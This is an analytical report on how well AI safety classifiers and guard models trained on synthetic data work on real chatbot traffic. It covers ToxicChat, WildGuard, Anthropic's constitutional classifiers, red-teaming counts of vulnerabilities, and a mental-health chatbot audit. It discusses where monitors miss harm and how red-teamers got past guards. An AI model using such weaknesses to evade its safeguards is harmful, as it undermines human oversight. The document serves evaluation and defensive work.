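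Repetition makes the logs less informative than their size suggests. One jailbreak prompt asking for sexually explicit stories appears 3,903 times in WildChat but comes from only 211 users. A classifier that recognises this one text would be right thousands of times. Zheng and colleagues found clusters of near-identical messages that scripts may have submitted. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots changes over time, uses a later release, WildChat-4.8M, but excludes everything from September 2024 onwards because of large spikes in non-conversational activity.

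The logs also lack much of what a classifier reads in a current product. People typed into a plain text box, without the files, memory and search results that Anthropic's classifiers check on Fable 5. The chatbots were from 2023 and early 2024. The WildChat researchers removed personal details before publication, and the LMSYS-Chat-1M researchers tried to remove whole conversations that contained them. ToxicChat leaves out follow-up messages, non-English messages and messages of fewer than three words.

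A classifier may have been trained on the same public log used to test it. WildGuard, an open guard model, was trained on prompts from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. ToxicChat and part of LMSYS-Chat-1M come from the same Vicuna demo, and their collection periods overlap by up to twelve days, so some ToxicChat test messages could be in WildGuard's training set.

### ToxicChat in 2023

In *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether moderation models built for social media would work on messages to chatbots. They suspected not, because people post opinions on social media but give chatbots instructions, which can sound friendly even when the aim is harmful. For example, one user asked Vicuna to pretend to be Stephen King and swear freely.

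To save work, the researchers first scored messages for toxicity with Perspective, a moderation service trained on online comments. In the first batch of 7,599 messages, they labelled the 4,668 with the lowest scores as non-toxic without reading them. In a trial, this rule would have missed 1 of 48 toxic messages. They read the rest, discussed disagreements and used GPT-4 to look for toxic messages they had overlooked.

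They then tested two moderation services and several versions of RoBERTa, a small language model, each trained on a different dataset. The table gives sensitivity, positive predictive value and their harmonic mean, F1 (twice their product divided by their sum), which is low if either is low.

| Model or training data | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 2.7% | 90.9% | 5.3 |
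| OpenAI's moderation service | 11.7% | 84.3% | 20.6 |
| RoBERTa, tweets | 15.9% | 22.6% | 18.6 |
| RoBERTa, online comments | 19.0% | 57.1% | 28.4 |
| RoBERTa, hate speech written by GPT-3 | 61.3% | 20.4% | 30.5 |
| RoBERTa, sentences from the web | 67.5% | 36.9% | 47.7 |
| RoBERTa, abuse in conversations with older chatbots | 46.7% | 59.5% | 51.6 |
| RoBERTa, ToxicChat's own training half | 68.7% | 75.9% | 72.1 |

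The two services were usually right when they flagged a message, but they missed nearly all the toxic ones. The threshold was part of the problem. In the trial, higher scores generally went with more toxicity, but no threshold separated toxic messages from non-toxic ones well.

The classifier trained on GPT-3's text, by contrast, caught most toxic messages and 80% of jailbreaks, but four out of five of its flags were wrong. This is an early example of synthetic training data failing on real users, but it doesn't establish that the machine-written text caused the failure. The training set, ToxiGen, covers only hate speech and contains no chatbot requests. Classifiers trained on human-written tweets and comments had even lower F1 scores, and the best outside training set was the one closest to chatbot conversations.

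The F1 of 72.1 in the last row is an internal validation result, because Lin and colleagues randomly split messages from the same two weeks. F1 rose only to 72.6 when the classifier also read Vicuna's reply, and was 63.3 when it read the reply alone.

### WildGuard in 2024

In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) trained a guard model on 86,759 examples, about 87% of them synthetic. Another 11% came from existing datasets written by human annotators, and 1,888 examples, or 2%, were real users' prompts from the chat logs WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. The synthetic examples included jailbreaks built from tactics the researchers extracted from the same two logs.

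WildGuardTest consists of synthetic prompts that came from the same procedure as the training data but were held back for testing. Three people labeled each prompt, so the labels are more reliable than those of a typical synthetic test set, but the text is no more realistic. The next table compares F1 for detecting harmful prompts on WildGuardTest and ToxicChat.

| Guard | WildGuardTest (synthetic) | ToxicChat (real) | Difference |
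|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 88.9 | 70.8 | −18.1 |
| GPT-4 with instructions | 87.9 | 68.3 | −19.6 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive setting | 78.5 | 70.0 | −8.5 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive setting | 71.5 | 73.0 | +1.5 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 70.9 | 47.1 | −23.8 |
| Llama Guard | 56.0 | 61.6 | +5.6 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 12.1 | 25.4 | +13.3 |

Llama Guard 2 scored 15 points higher than the original Llama Guard on the synthetic set but about 15 points lower on real prompts, so choosing a classifier by its synthetic score could have been a mistake.

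The change in prevalence could explain all of WildGuard's 18-point fall in F1, without any failure of transfer. About 46% of the WildGuardTest prompts are harmful, compared with 13% of the ToxicChat prompts that Rao and colleagues used. F1 depends on positive predictive value, which falls as harm becomes rarer. If WildGuard's sensitivity and positive predictive value on its own test were both 88.9%, which would give the reported F1, its false positive rate would be about 9.5%. With the same sensitivity and false positive rate on ToxicChat, its positive predictive value would drop to 58% and its F1 to about 70, almost exactly its actual score. The same calculation gives about 68 for GPT-4, which scored 68.3.

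The prediction depends on how WildGuard's errors divide between misses and false alarms. If its sensitivity on the synthetic test was 93% and its positive predictive value was 85%, the predicted F1 on ToxicChat is 64. If those two figures are swapped, the predicted F1 is 76. WildGuard may therefore have lost or gained a few points for other reasons.

The guards whose F1 rose on real text must have caught a larger share of the harmful prompts or flagged a smaller share of the harmless ones. Harmful prompts are rarer there, which would have lowered F1 if both error rates had stayed the same. One likely reason for the rise is that the synthetic test is harder in some respects. Nearly half of its prompts use jailbreak tactics, compared with about 3% of the ToxicChat prompts. On the synthetic set, Llama Guard's F1 was 70.5 for direct prompts and 32.6 for those with jailbreak tactics.

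### Real text or a different definition of harm

ToxicChat and WildGuardTest also use different definitions of harm. Lin and colleagues based ToxicChat's labels on an existing definition of offensive language, while Rao and colleagues labelled WildGuardTest using 13 categories, including copyright violations, private information and false or misleading information. About a third of the harmful prompts in WildGuardTest concern privacy, copyright or misinformation, which OpenAI's moderation service isn't designed to detect. Its score of 12.1 on WildGuardTest is therefore partly due to this difference in policy.

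Rao and colleagues avoided some of this confusion by changing the training data and keeping the tests the same. They retrained WildGuard without the 1,888 real prompts. Its F1 fell by 10.3 points on ToxicChat but by only 0.2 on WildGuardTest, so a developer with only that synthetic test would have seen almost no benefit from the real prompts. The average over five public test sets fell by 2.2 points, and ToxicChat accounted for nearly all of that loss.

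The 10.3-point difference is the study's best evidence that real text matters, since neither the test's prevalence nor its labels changed. But the real prompts also had labels from OpenAI's moderation service, so training on them may have brought WildGuard's definition of harm closer to ToxicChat's. Some of the training prompts may also appear in ToxicChat, which could account for part of the difference.

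In a cleaner comparison, the same people would relabel both sets under one written policy, and researchers would report sensitivity and the false positive rate instead of F1. Any remaining difference would come from the text and the mix of topics.

### More synthetic data, better and worse

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* reports a similar conflict between the two tests. Researchers at Apple trained a small model on existing datasets and then added up to a million generated prompts, half safe and half unsafe. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve.

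| Generated prompts added | F1, WildGuardTest | F1, ToxicChat | Area under curve, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.9 | 49.2 | 0.44 |
| 100,000 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 0.67 |
| 200,000 | 81.3 | 58.1 | 0.64 |
| 500,000 | 79.6 | 56.0 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 85.5 | 55.4 | 0.56 |

Training on the first 100,000 prompts considerably improved the classifier's performance on ToxicChat. Increasing the number to a million raised its score on the mostly synthetic test by 8 points but made it worse on real prompts. Prevalence can't explain this, because the test sets stayed the same.

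Choosing which synthetic prompts to keep worked better than adding more. The researchers compared each generated prompt with real ToxicChat messages and kept those above a similarity cut-off. F1 on ToxicChat rose from 55 to 77. This is encouraging, but it isn't external validation, because many of the generated prompts were variations on ToxicChat messages and the researchers also used ToxicChat messages to choose among them. The result shows what a developer might achieve with some labelled traffic from the product, but it is weak evidence of what a developer could achieve without any.

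In another experiment, the researchers trained the generator on examples that were difficult for the classifier, then trained the classifier on the generator's output. F1 on ToxicChat fell from 68.6 to 57.2, while the area under the curve rose from 0.74 to 0.78. Apparently the classifier had become better at ranking real prompts, but its threshold was no longer right for them. Judged by F1 alone, the new training data would have seemed to make the classifier worse.

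### Newer guards on real prompts

Recent models do better on ToxicChat than models from 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tests guard models that read a written policy and reason about it before deciding. The last column shows results on the test set that OpenAI released with Markov and colleagues' moderation system.

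| Model | F1, ToxicChat | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner | 81.3 | 82.8 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 81.0 | 79.8 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 79.9 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 79.3 | 82.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 75.9 | 78.7 |

OpenAI made the safeguard models by further training the two general-purpose gpt-oss models. The extra training raised the smaller model's F1 by about 4 points on each set and the larger one's by about 2.5, so the benefit carried over to real chatbot prompts. But OpenAI reports no score on a mostly synthetic set, so the table can't show how much these guards' F1 drops from synthetic to real text.

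Part of the improvement since 2024 may come from better definitions of harm. OpenAI wrote a short policy for ToxicChat and used its internal policies for the 2022 set. A guard that accepts a policy can adapt to the definition used in each test, which is also useful in a real product. Llama Guard 2 mostly applies the definition it learned. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform these reasoning guards.

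Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers a wider range of guards, including several from NVIDIA, its partner on the project. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, says it conducted the analysis independently. It ran every guard on 1,699 prompts from WildGuardTest, 5,083 from ToxicChat and 450 from XSTest, a handmade set that includes harmless questions with alarming words. The headline score is the average F1 over the three sets. ToxicChat's prompts, which come from real users, make up 70% of the test but only a third of that score, so a guard can rank well overall despite a poor result on them. The separate figures for sensitivity and the share of safe prompts allowed are a better guide to transfer.

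The firm wrote one broad policy for the guards that accept a policy and used it on all three sets. Under the version for gpt-oss-safeguard, a steamy romance scene between consenting adults is safe, but OpenAI's moderation service has a category for content meant to arouse sexual excitement. Sexual content is so common in the LMSYS logs that this rule could considerably change a guard's apparent sensitivity, even if the guard understood every message.

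Scores reported on ToxicChat may be based on different messages. Rao and colleagues used only the 2,853 test messages that people had labelled by hand. Artificial Analysis used almost the whole test half, including more than 2,000 messages that the original researchers had labelled non-toxic because of their low Perspective scores. Adding these messages lowers the toxic share from 13% to 7%. With the error rates assumed for WildGuard above, F1 would fall from about 70 to 57. The real fall should be smaller because most of the extra messages are easy to recognise as harmless.

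### Mental health conversations in WildChat

Definitions matter even more for less obvious harms. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to look for mental health content in 620,699 conversations from WildChat-4.8M. The model scored each conversation from 0 to 2 on four scales: how central mental health was, whether the user sought help, how much clinical language appeared and how severe the distress was.

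A broad definition, which required only some mental health content, covered 4.90% of conversations. A narrow definition, which required a real person explicitly seeking help for a psychological problem, covered 1,317 conversations, or 0.21%. The two estimates of prevalence differed by a factor of 23.

To check the classifier, two people independently labelled a random sample of 370 conversations as related to mental health or not, and a third resolved the 22 disagreements. The classifier flagged 87% of the conversations related to mental health (its sensitivity) and 5% of the others (its false positive rate). Its positive predictive value was 67%, so about a third of its flags were wrong.

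These percentages imply that about 39 of the 370 conversations were related to mental health and that the classifier identified 34 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 73% to 96% for its sensitivity. This result is useful for mental health conversations in general.

However, the check does not match the prevalence estimates well. The same percentages imply that the classifier flagged about 51 of the 370 conversations, or 14%, nearly three times the 4.90% it flagged in the full set under the broad definition. A random sample would very rarely differ that much by chance, so the check may have used a different cut-off from the broad definition or a different selection of conversations. If the 5% false positive rate did apply to the broad definition, false positives alone could account for all of the 4.90%.

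The check provides almost no evidence about how well the classifier detects severe cases. At a prevalence of 0.21%, a sample of 370 conversations contains fewer than one that meets the narrow definition, on average, and there is a 46% chance that it contains none. Many people who meet that definition are not in crisis, so severe cases must be rarer still. The 87% sensitivity comes almost entirely from milder conversations, and the classifier could miss most suicidal users with no noticeable change in that figure.

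The false positive rate is also too uncertain for a category this rare. Even if the reviewers had found no false alarms under the narrow definition, the rate could still be as high as 0.8% by the rule of three. That is almost four times the share of conversations the classifier put in this category, so all 1,317 of them could be mistakes. The published interval of 0.20% to 0.22% leaves out this uncertainty because it reflects only the number of conversations sampled. Reviewers could estimate how many of the 1,317 are false alarms by reading a few hundred of them, but finding the severe cases that the classifier missed would take far more reading.

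## What measurements in live products have found

Companies that run chatbots can test classifiers on conversations that outside researchers never see. Most of what they have published is about false alarms, which are much easier to measure than missed harm.

### Anthropic's false alarms

Anthropic has published seven such measurements for classifiers trained largely on synthetic data. All but the third covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

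| System | Threshold | Result on production traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype, 2025 | Set to put robustness first | About 44% refused |
| Improved version, 2025 | Reset to reduce false alarms | About 1.74% refused |
| Chemical-weapons version, 2025 | Limits on WildChat and a second test set | Refusals up by 0.38 percentage points |
| Separate input and output classifiers, 2026 | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.073% refused |
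| Exchange classifier, 2026 | 0.1% of WildChat | 0.038% refused |
| Two-stage system, 2026 | 0.1% of WildChat for the second stage alone | 0.036% refused |
| Probe and classifier combined, 2026 | Tuned for production | 0.050% flagged |

Sharma and colleagues built the prototype classifier for a contest in which people tried to get past it. It refused 44% of traffic, and nearly all of those refusals must have been false alarms, because requests for help with the weapons it screened for make up a far smaller share of traffic.

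To reduce false alarms, the researchers greatly extended the list of harmless topics, used more training data, reworded that data in more ways and reset the thresholds. Under the same rules as the prototype, the improved version refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic.

A higher threshold alone could have produced much of that fall, while missing more attacks. But fewer of the contest's attacks succeeded against the improved version than against the prototype, so it had probably become better at ranking too. The comparison favours the newer version somewhat, because the contestants had designed their attacks to beat the prototype.

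Sharma and colleagues measured the 0.38-point increase by testing the chemical-weapons version on 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations. The increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals and has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.23 to 0.59 points. The fall from 1.74% is poor evidence of a better classifier, because this version covered only chemical weapons.

The researchers tried many pairs of values for its two thresholds, one for the classifier that reads requests and one for the classifier that reads answers. They kept the pair that caught the most attacks in a constructed test set while staying within three limits. The first allowed at most 0.5 points of added false alarms on multi-turn WildChat conversations. The other two, both 5%, applied to single-turn WildChat requests and to OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful. The increase on Claude.ai stayed within the 0.5-point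 limit, although the upper end of its interval slightly exceeds that limit.

The classifiers' false-positive rate was much higher than average on questions about chemistry. Of 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry, the chatbot refused 3.6% by itself and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the increase on general traffic. The classifiers also flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, and 26% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers generally had fewer false positives at the same level of robustness, so the problem may shrink as models improve.

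### Why the 2025 and 2026 figures are hard to compare

*Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its final figure of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a fall of nearly eightfold. Much of the technology changed between the two. The 2025 system judged requests and answers separately, while the exchange classifier reads each answer together with its request. The two-stage system adds a smaller classifier in front, which passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the final system, a linear probe on the chatbot's activations screens traffic first and passes on about 5.5%. The decision on those exchanges combines the probe's score with a separate classifier's.

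But the 2025 figure, unlike the other, is an increase in refusals, so it leaves out flagged conversations that the chatbot would have refused anyway. The earlier system's flag rate was therefore at least 0.38%, and the comparison may understate the improvement.

However, part of the apparent fall could come from the difference in units alone. Sharma and colleagues sampled conversations, which can contain several queries, while the 2026 figures are shares of queries.

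The 2026 classifiers also covered four kinds of weapon instead of one, which should have produced more flags. They screened traffic for newer models, whose users may have asked for different things.

The final system's 0.05% rate comes from a shadow deployment, in which the classifier ran without blocking anything, on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026. With a month of traffic, sampling error is probably negligible. The rate could still change once the system starts blocking, because someone whose harmless question is refused may rephrase it and trigger the classifier again.

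The final system flagged slightly more traffic than the exchange classifier or the two-stage system. Its main advantage was that it used about an eighth of the two-stage system's computation.

### How well a threshold carried over

Three of the 2026 systems had thresholds based on a target flag rate of 0.1% on WildChat. At that rate, each would have refused about 1,000 of every million production queries, but they refused about 730, 380 and 360.

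Predictions from a public log were therefore the right order of magnitude, which is useful for a rate this low. They were all too high, so fewer users would be annoyed than predicted. But the prediction was nearly three times too high for one system and only 1.4 times too high for another, so a developer couldn't correct it with a fixed conversion factor.

WildChat's anonymous users may send more suspicious requests than Anthropic's customers. Some of the difference may also come from the units, if the WildChat rate counted whole conversations. Some of the two-stage system's drop came from its design. Anthropic set the second stage's threshold as if that stage worked alone, and adding a first stage can only remove flags.

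Chance can also affect a threshold this strict. If a developer sets the threshold to flag 0.1% of 10,000 logged conversations, it depends on only the ten highest-scoring ones, so the true flag rate on similar conversations could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

A flag rate below the target also has a drawback. If Anthropic was willing to refuse 0.1% of production queries, it could have lowered the thresholds and probably caught more attacks. It had to run the classifiers on its own traffic to learn that it had room to do this.

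These results come from applying a threshold chosen on one collection of real conversations to another. Anthropic did not rely on a threshold chosen on synthetic dialogues, so the results don't measure how well one would work on real conversations.

### What a flag rate says about errors

When harmful queries are rare, the flag rate gives an approximate upper bound on the false positive rate, even if nobody reads the conversations. If the final system flagged 0.05% of queries, it can't have flagged much more than 0.05% of the harmless ones. This is strong evidence that a classifier trained largely on synthetic data can have a low false positive rate on real traffic.

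The flag rate is almost useless for estimating sensitivity. Suppose that 10 queries in a million are real attempts to get help with a weapon, and that the classifier flags 490 harmless queries. The flag rate is then 0.050% if the classifier catches all ten attempts and 0.049% if it catches none.

Anthropic's evidence about missed attacks comes from red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to defeat the system. Participants looked for a single method that would get detailed answers to most of eight forbidden questions. *Constitutional Classifiers++* defines a high-risk vulnerability as a method that got answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. Participants found one such vulnerability in the final system, in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found 13 in the separate input and output classifiers,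 in 695,000 attempts.

That is a lower rate, but it depends on a single discovery. If the final system had been as vulnerable as the older one, participants would have found about four such methods on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. Attempts by the same person also build on one another, and Anthropic changed the bounties and questions between systems.

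The researchers also ran their classifiers on about 7,000 stored exchanges from red-teamers whose work had not gone into the training data. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded against the best probe. This is encouraging for transfer because people devised the attacks. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, even though they all flagged the same share of WildChat.

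Sensitivity on live traffic also depends on how well the classifier catches harmful requests from people who ask once, in their own words, without thinking about the classifier. These people may be easier to catch than red-teamers, or their requests may be too vague to look harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* suggests that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers.

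### A newer product with more false alarms

The low rates of early 2026 don't apply to all of Anthropic's later products. For Fable 5's release, Anthropic chose a larger "safety margin" than for earlier models. This margin consists of harmless or low-risk requests that the classifier blocks because they are close to the boundary.

Anthropic said the classifiers switched users to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. The website Tech Jack Solutions pointed out that this figure doesn't show which kinds of request were involved or the false positive rate on ordinary software work.

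This rate looks a hundred times higher than 0.05%, but the difference in units again exaggerates the gap. If each session contains 50 requests, and each request has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, about 4.9% of sessions will contain at least one flag.

Anthropic estimated that one set of restrictions, on using Fable 5 to develop frontier language models, would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Fortune (2026). At first, users could not see when these restrictions applied. The company later apologised, made them visible and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. Invisible restrictions deprive a company of evidence about false positives, since users can't report the ones they don't notice.

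In outside tests, Fable 5's safeguards flagged requests much more often on some benchmarks than on others. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports results on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18%, but only 55.56% when testers counted refusals by its safeguards as failures. The safeguards therefore blocked roughly 40% of the questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of longer tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and 17.6% of those that its safeguards diverted to an older model. The combined pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of the tasks.

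Benchmark questions are a poor sample of what scientists ask, and the safeguards deliberately covered a wide area of biology. Even so, many biologists could find a product hard to use despite a rate below 5% of sessions.

### What Google and OpenAI have disclosed

Google has used the work of Kramár and colleagues to deploy probes in Gemini that guard against cyberattacks. Their paper's main results are error rates on test sets, some of which contain real traffic. For the harmless examples, the researchers trained on traffic from one Google service and tested on traffic from another, which is a stricter test than a random split. In this test, the rolling-window probe had a false positive rate of 0.7% on ordinary harmless prompts.

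The rate is 14 times Anthropic's 0.05%, but requests for help with cyberattacks resemble ordinary programming far more than weapons questions resemble ordinary chat. The probe can also pass uncertain cases to a language model, so some of its flags may never reach a user. The test results guided the design of the probes deployed in Gemini, but they don't measure how those probes perform there.

OpenAI has been less specific about its cyber safeguards. *Cybersecurity checks*, a page for developers, says that the company is still calibrating them and that they may occasionally flag legitimate security research. When signals pass certain thresholds, OpenAI may temporarily limit access to the model while it reviews the activity. It expects this to affect "only a small portion of traffic" but gives no figure, so a security firm can't tell how often to expect an interruption.

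OpenAI also publishes error rates on what it calls Production Benchmarks. Like its mental health tests, these consist of deliberately difficult cases and don't represent average traffic, as OpenAI notes in its system cards for GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.3-Codex. The benchmarks measure how often the chatbot's answers break OpenAI's policies, so a classifier could miss every one of those answers without changing the score.

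### Missed harm in a mental health app

Stamatis and colleagues audited Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, for errors that flag rates can't reveal. They randomly sampled 20,000 conversations from users who had agreed to share data for research, half from September and half from December 2025.

The chatbot Ash has two ways to respond when a user mentions suicide or self-harm. It can recommend a crisis line in its reply, and a separate classifier reads the user's messages and displays a banner with crisis resources if it detects a risk. Stamatis and colleagues say this classifier was trained on real usage data instead of examples invented by developers. The audit is therefore a comparison case and can't measure how well synthetic training transfers.

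An LLM judge read every session four times. When it flagged a session that the classifier had passed, two psychologists reviewed the session, and a third settled disagreements.

| | September | December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's flags needed, out of four readings | 1 | 3 | |
| Sessions flagged by the judge | 576 | 224 | 800 |
| Of these, caught by the classifier | 300 | 156 | 456 |
| Sent to clinicians | 276 | 68 | 344 |
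| Confirmed as involving suicide or self-harm | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Confirmed, with no crisis resources given | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The classifier missed 80 sessions that clinicians confirmed and caught 456 that they didn't review. If all 456 were correct, its sensitivity among the sessions flagged by the judge was 456/536, or about 85%. Any false alarms among the 456 would lower that estimate. With 100 false alarms, for example, sensitivity would be 356/436, or about 82%.

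The chatbot made up for nearly all of these misses. It gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 sessions, and all three failures involved self-harm without suicidal thoughts. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm. The classifier missed later messages that contained only the code, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and offered help. A user simulator would be unlikely to invent such a code, and a classifier would need the earlier explanation to interpret it.

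The judge's rule changed between batches because the September rule produced more false alarms than clinicians could keep reviewing. Of the 276 sessions they read in September, 231 involved no suicide or self-harm. The change explains most of the drop in flagged sessions from 576 to 224, since the judge would have flagged 258 sessions in September under the December rule.

The stricter rule might have hidden some failures in December. The September data are somewhat reassuring, because none of the 318 sessions that the judge flagged only once or twice was a failure. By the rule of three, the failure rate for such sessions could still be as high as 0.94%, or about three in 318 sessions.

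### Three failures and four denominators

The audit's main figure is a failure rate of 0.38%, or 3 failures in the 800 sessions that the judge flagged. But those 800 include 264 sessions in which clinicians found no suicide or self-harm, so Ash had no reason to offer crisis resources in them.

| Denominator | Sessions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All sampled sessions | 20,000 | 0.015% |
| Flagged by the judge | 800 | 0.38% |
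| Flagged by the judge, then caught by the classifier or confirmed by clinicians | 536 | 0.56% |
| Missed by the classifier and confirmed by clinicians | 80 | 3.75% |

Stamatis and colleagues define their main measure as the share of clinician-confirmed sessions in which neither the classifier nor the chatbot provided crisis resources. By that definition, the rate is 3 of 80, or 3.75%. This overstates the whole product's failure rate because clinicians saw only the sessions that the classifier had missed, but it is a fair measure of how often the chatbot also failed when the classifier did. For the whole product, 0.56% is closer to the usual meaning of a false negative rate. That figure is a minimum because some of the sessions the classifier flagged may have been false positives.

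These rates exclude any failures the judge missed, which is why the first version of the paper called 0.38% a lower bound on the false negative rate. The revised version calls it a rate within the audit's own pipeline and adds a check on randomly chosen sessions.

### The random sample of 600

For this check, clinicians read 600 of the 20,000 sessions without knowing what the judge or the classifier had decided. They found suicide or self-harm in six, and the chatbot had provided crisis resources in all six. The judge had also flagged all six, along with five sessions that involved neither suicide nor self-harm.

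Stamatis and colleagues found no failures in 600 sessions and calculate that failures occur in at most about 0.5% of all sessions. But only about 1% of the sampled sessions involved suicide or self-harm, so a failure rate of 0.5% of all sessions would mean that Ash failed in half of the sessions involving those risks. The six successes are similarly compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%.

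The paper also estimates that the 20,000 sessions contained between 3 and 5.5 failures. The upper figure is based on the judge finding 54% of the failures, the lowest sensitivity consistent with its six successes out of six. This calculation assumes that the judge was as good at finding failures as at finding other cases. If unusual wording misled the judge, the classifier and the chatbot all at once, the real number could be higher. The random sample alone can't rule out 100 failures.

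The sample also suggests that the classifier's sensitivity was well below 85%. If 1% of the 20,000 sessions involved suicide or self-harm, there were about 200 such sessions. The classifier missed at least 80 of them, so its sensitivity was at most 60%. The 1% estimate is uncertain because it rests on only six cases, and the true share could have been as high as 2.2%. That would mean about 430 such sessions and a sensitivity of at most about 81%. For all 456 sessions the classifier flagged to be real cases, at least 2.7% of sessions must have involved suicide or self-harm, and a random sample of 600 would then contain six or fewer cases less than 1% of the time. Many of the flagged sessions were therefore probably false alarms, unless the clinicians who read the random sample applied the definition more strictly.

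### Independence and what the audit compares

Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot, and a fifth, at New York University, received some of his research funding from it. The transcripts are private, so outsiders can't check the labels. The paper's first version described the three failures more as edge cases than as real false negatives. The revised version describes the same circumstances but counts all three as false negatives. It also adds the blind sample, whose results make the weaknesses of the original estimate easier to see.

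The users may not be typical either. They had agreed to share their conversations, and they had chosen a mental health app, where they may describe their feelings more openly than someone who mentions self-harm to a general chatbot while asking for help with an essay.

Ash's classifier was trained on real conversations from the product it monitors, which should give it an advantage over one trained on synthetic dialogues, but it still missed at least 15% of the relevant sessions that the judge found. Low sensitivity in a live product is therefore not by itself evidence that synthetic training failed. To measure how much synthetic training hurts performance, Slingshot could run a second classifier, trained on synthetic dialogues, over the same 20,000 sessions and have clinicians review a random sample of the sessions on which the two disagree.

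## Correcting a classifier for real traffic and watching it afterwards

A validation study might find that a classifier ranks real conversations well but gives scores ten times too high, which a single number can correct. It might also find that the classifier misses most harmful requests buried in long documents, which calls for new training. Medical researchers call such corrections model updating and order them by how much new data each needs. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a guide for medical researchers, repeats an older rule that nobody should update a model before measuring how it performs in the new setting.

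### Five sizes of correction

| Update | What changes | Numbers to estimate | Can the ranking change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move the threshold | Which scores lead to a flag | 1 | No |
| Re-estimate the intercept | Every logit shifts by the same amount | 1 | No |
| Re-estimate intercept and slope | Every logit shifts and stretches | 2 | Not if the slope is positive |
| Refit | The weight of every existing input | All the weights | Yes |
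| Extend | The classifier reads something new | All the weights and more | Yes |

Moving the threshold comes first because it may need no labels. Anthropic's target of flagging 0.1% of WildChat, for example, required only scores.

The next two updates do need labelled conversations. Both use the same formula, in which p is the old probability and p′ the corrected one:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

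To re-estimate only the intercept, the developer fixes b at 1 and fits a to the data. The prior correction also fixes b at 1, but the developer calculates a from two prevalences. Estimating both a and b is known in machine learning as Platt scaling.

With a = −2 and b = 0.5, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.57 and a score of 0.9 becomes 0.29. Multiplying every logit by a positive b and then adding the constant a keeps the scores in the same order, so the AUROC can't change. If a disguised request for a weapon scores 0.2 and a crime novel scores 0.6, no choice of a and positive b will put the request above the novel. A negative b would reverse every pair, which helps only if the classifier ranks worse than chance.

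Lowering the threshold would also catch any conversation that recalibration catches. Recalibration is useful because it turns the scores into probabilities, which let a developer set the threshold according to how many false alarms they would accept to catch one harmful conversation.

### Choosing how much to change

A larger update can fix more faults, but it can also fit chance patterns in a small sample. *A closed testing procedure to select an appropriate method* (Vergouwe, Nieboer and colleagues, 2017) proposes choosing between updates with likelihood ratio tests, which measure whether a more flexible model improves the fit to the new data by more than chance would explain, given how many extra parameters it estimates.

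1. Compare a full refit with the original model. If the refit is not significantly better, keep the original.
2. Otherwise, compare the refit with a new intercept alone. If the refit is not significantly better, change only the intercept.
3. Otherwise, compare the refit with a new intercept and slope. If the refit is not significantly better, change those two numbers. If it is, use the refit.

Running the tests separately and acting on any significant result would too often lead to changes in a model that needed none. In simulations where the original model was correct, the closed procedure changed it 5% to 8% of the time, compared with a target of 5%.

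Vergouwe and colleagues tried the procedure on three clinical models.

| What the model predicts | New patients | Patients with the outcome | Calibration intercept | Calibration slope | Update selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing prostate cancer | 278 | 136 | 2.58 | 1.01 | Intercept |
| Death after brain injury | 822 | 281 | −0.01 | 1.25 | Refit |
| Serious infection in feverish children | 2,019 | 223 | −0.18 | 0.96 | Refit |

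In the prostate example, the real odds were about 13 times the predicted odds. Refitting all seven weights gave a far better model than the original, so a researcher who compared only those two would have chosen the refit. But the refit was not significantly better than the original model with a new intercept, and it overfitted. Its estimated calibration slope in further patients was 0.86, and only 0.76 when the researchers refitted the model on the first 100 men.

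The first two examples also show why the prior correction is a poor substitute for labels. In the cancer example, the share of patients with slow-growing cancer rose from 20% in the original data to 49% in the new data, which accounts for only about 1.4 of the 2.58 shift. In the brain injury example, deaths rose from 24% to 34%, but the intercept was already almost perfect because the new patients' ages and injuries explained the extra deaths. Adding the prior correction of about 0.5 would have made it worse. A chatbot company that knows only that harm has become more common likewise can't tell how much to correct its scores, or whether to correct them at all.

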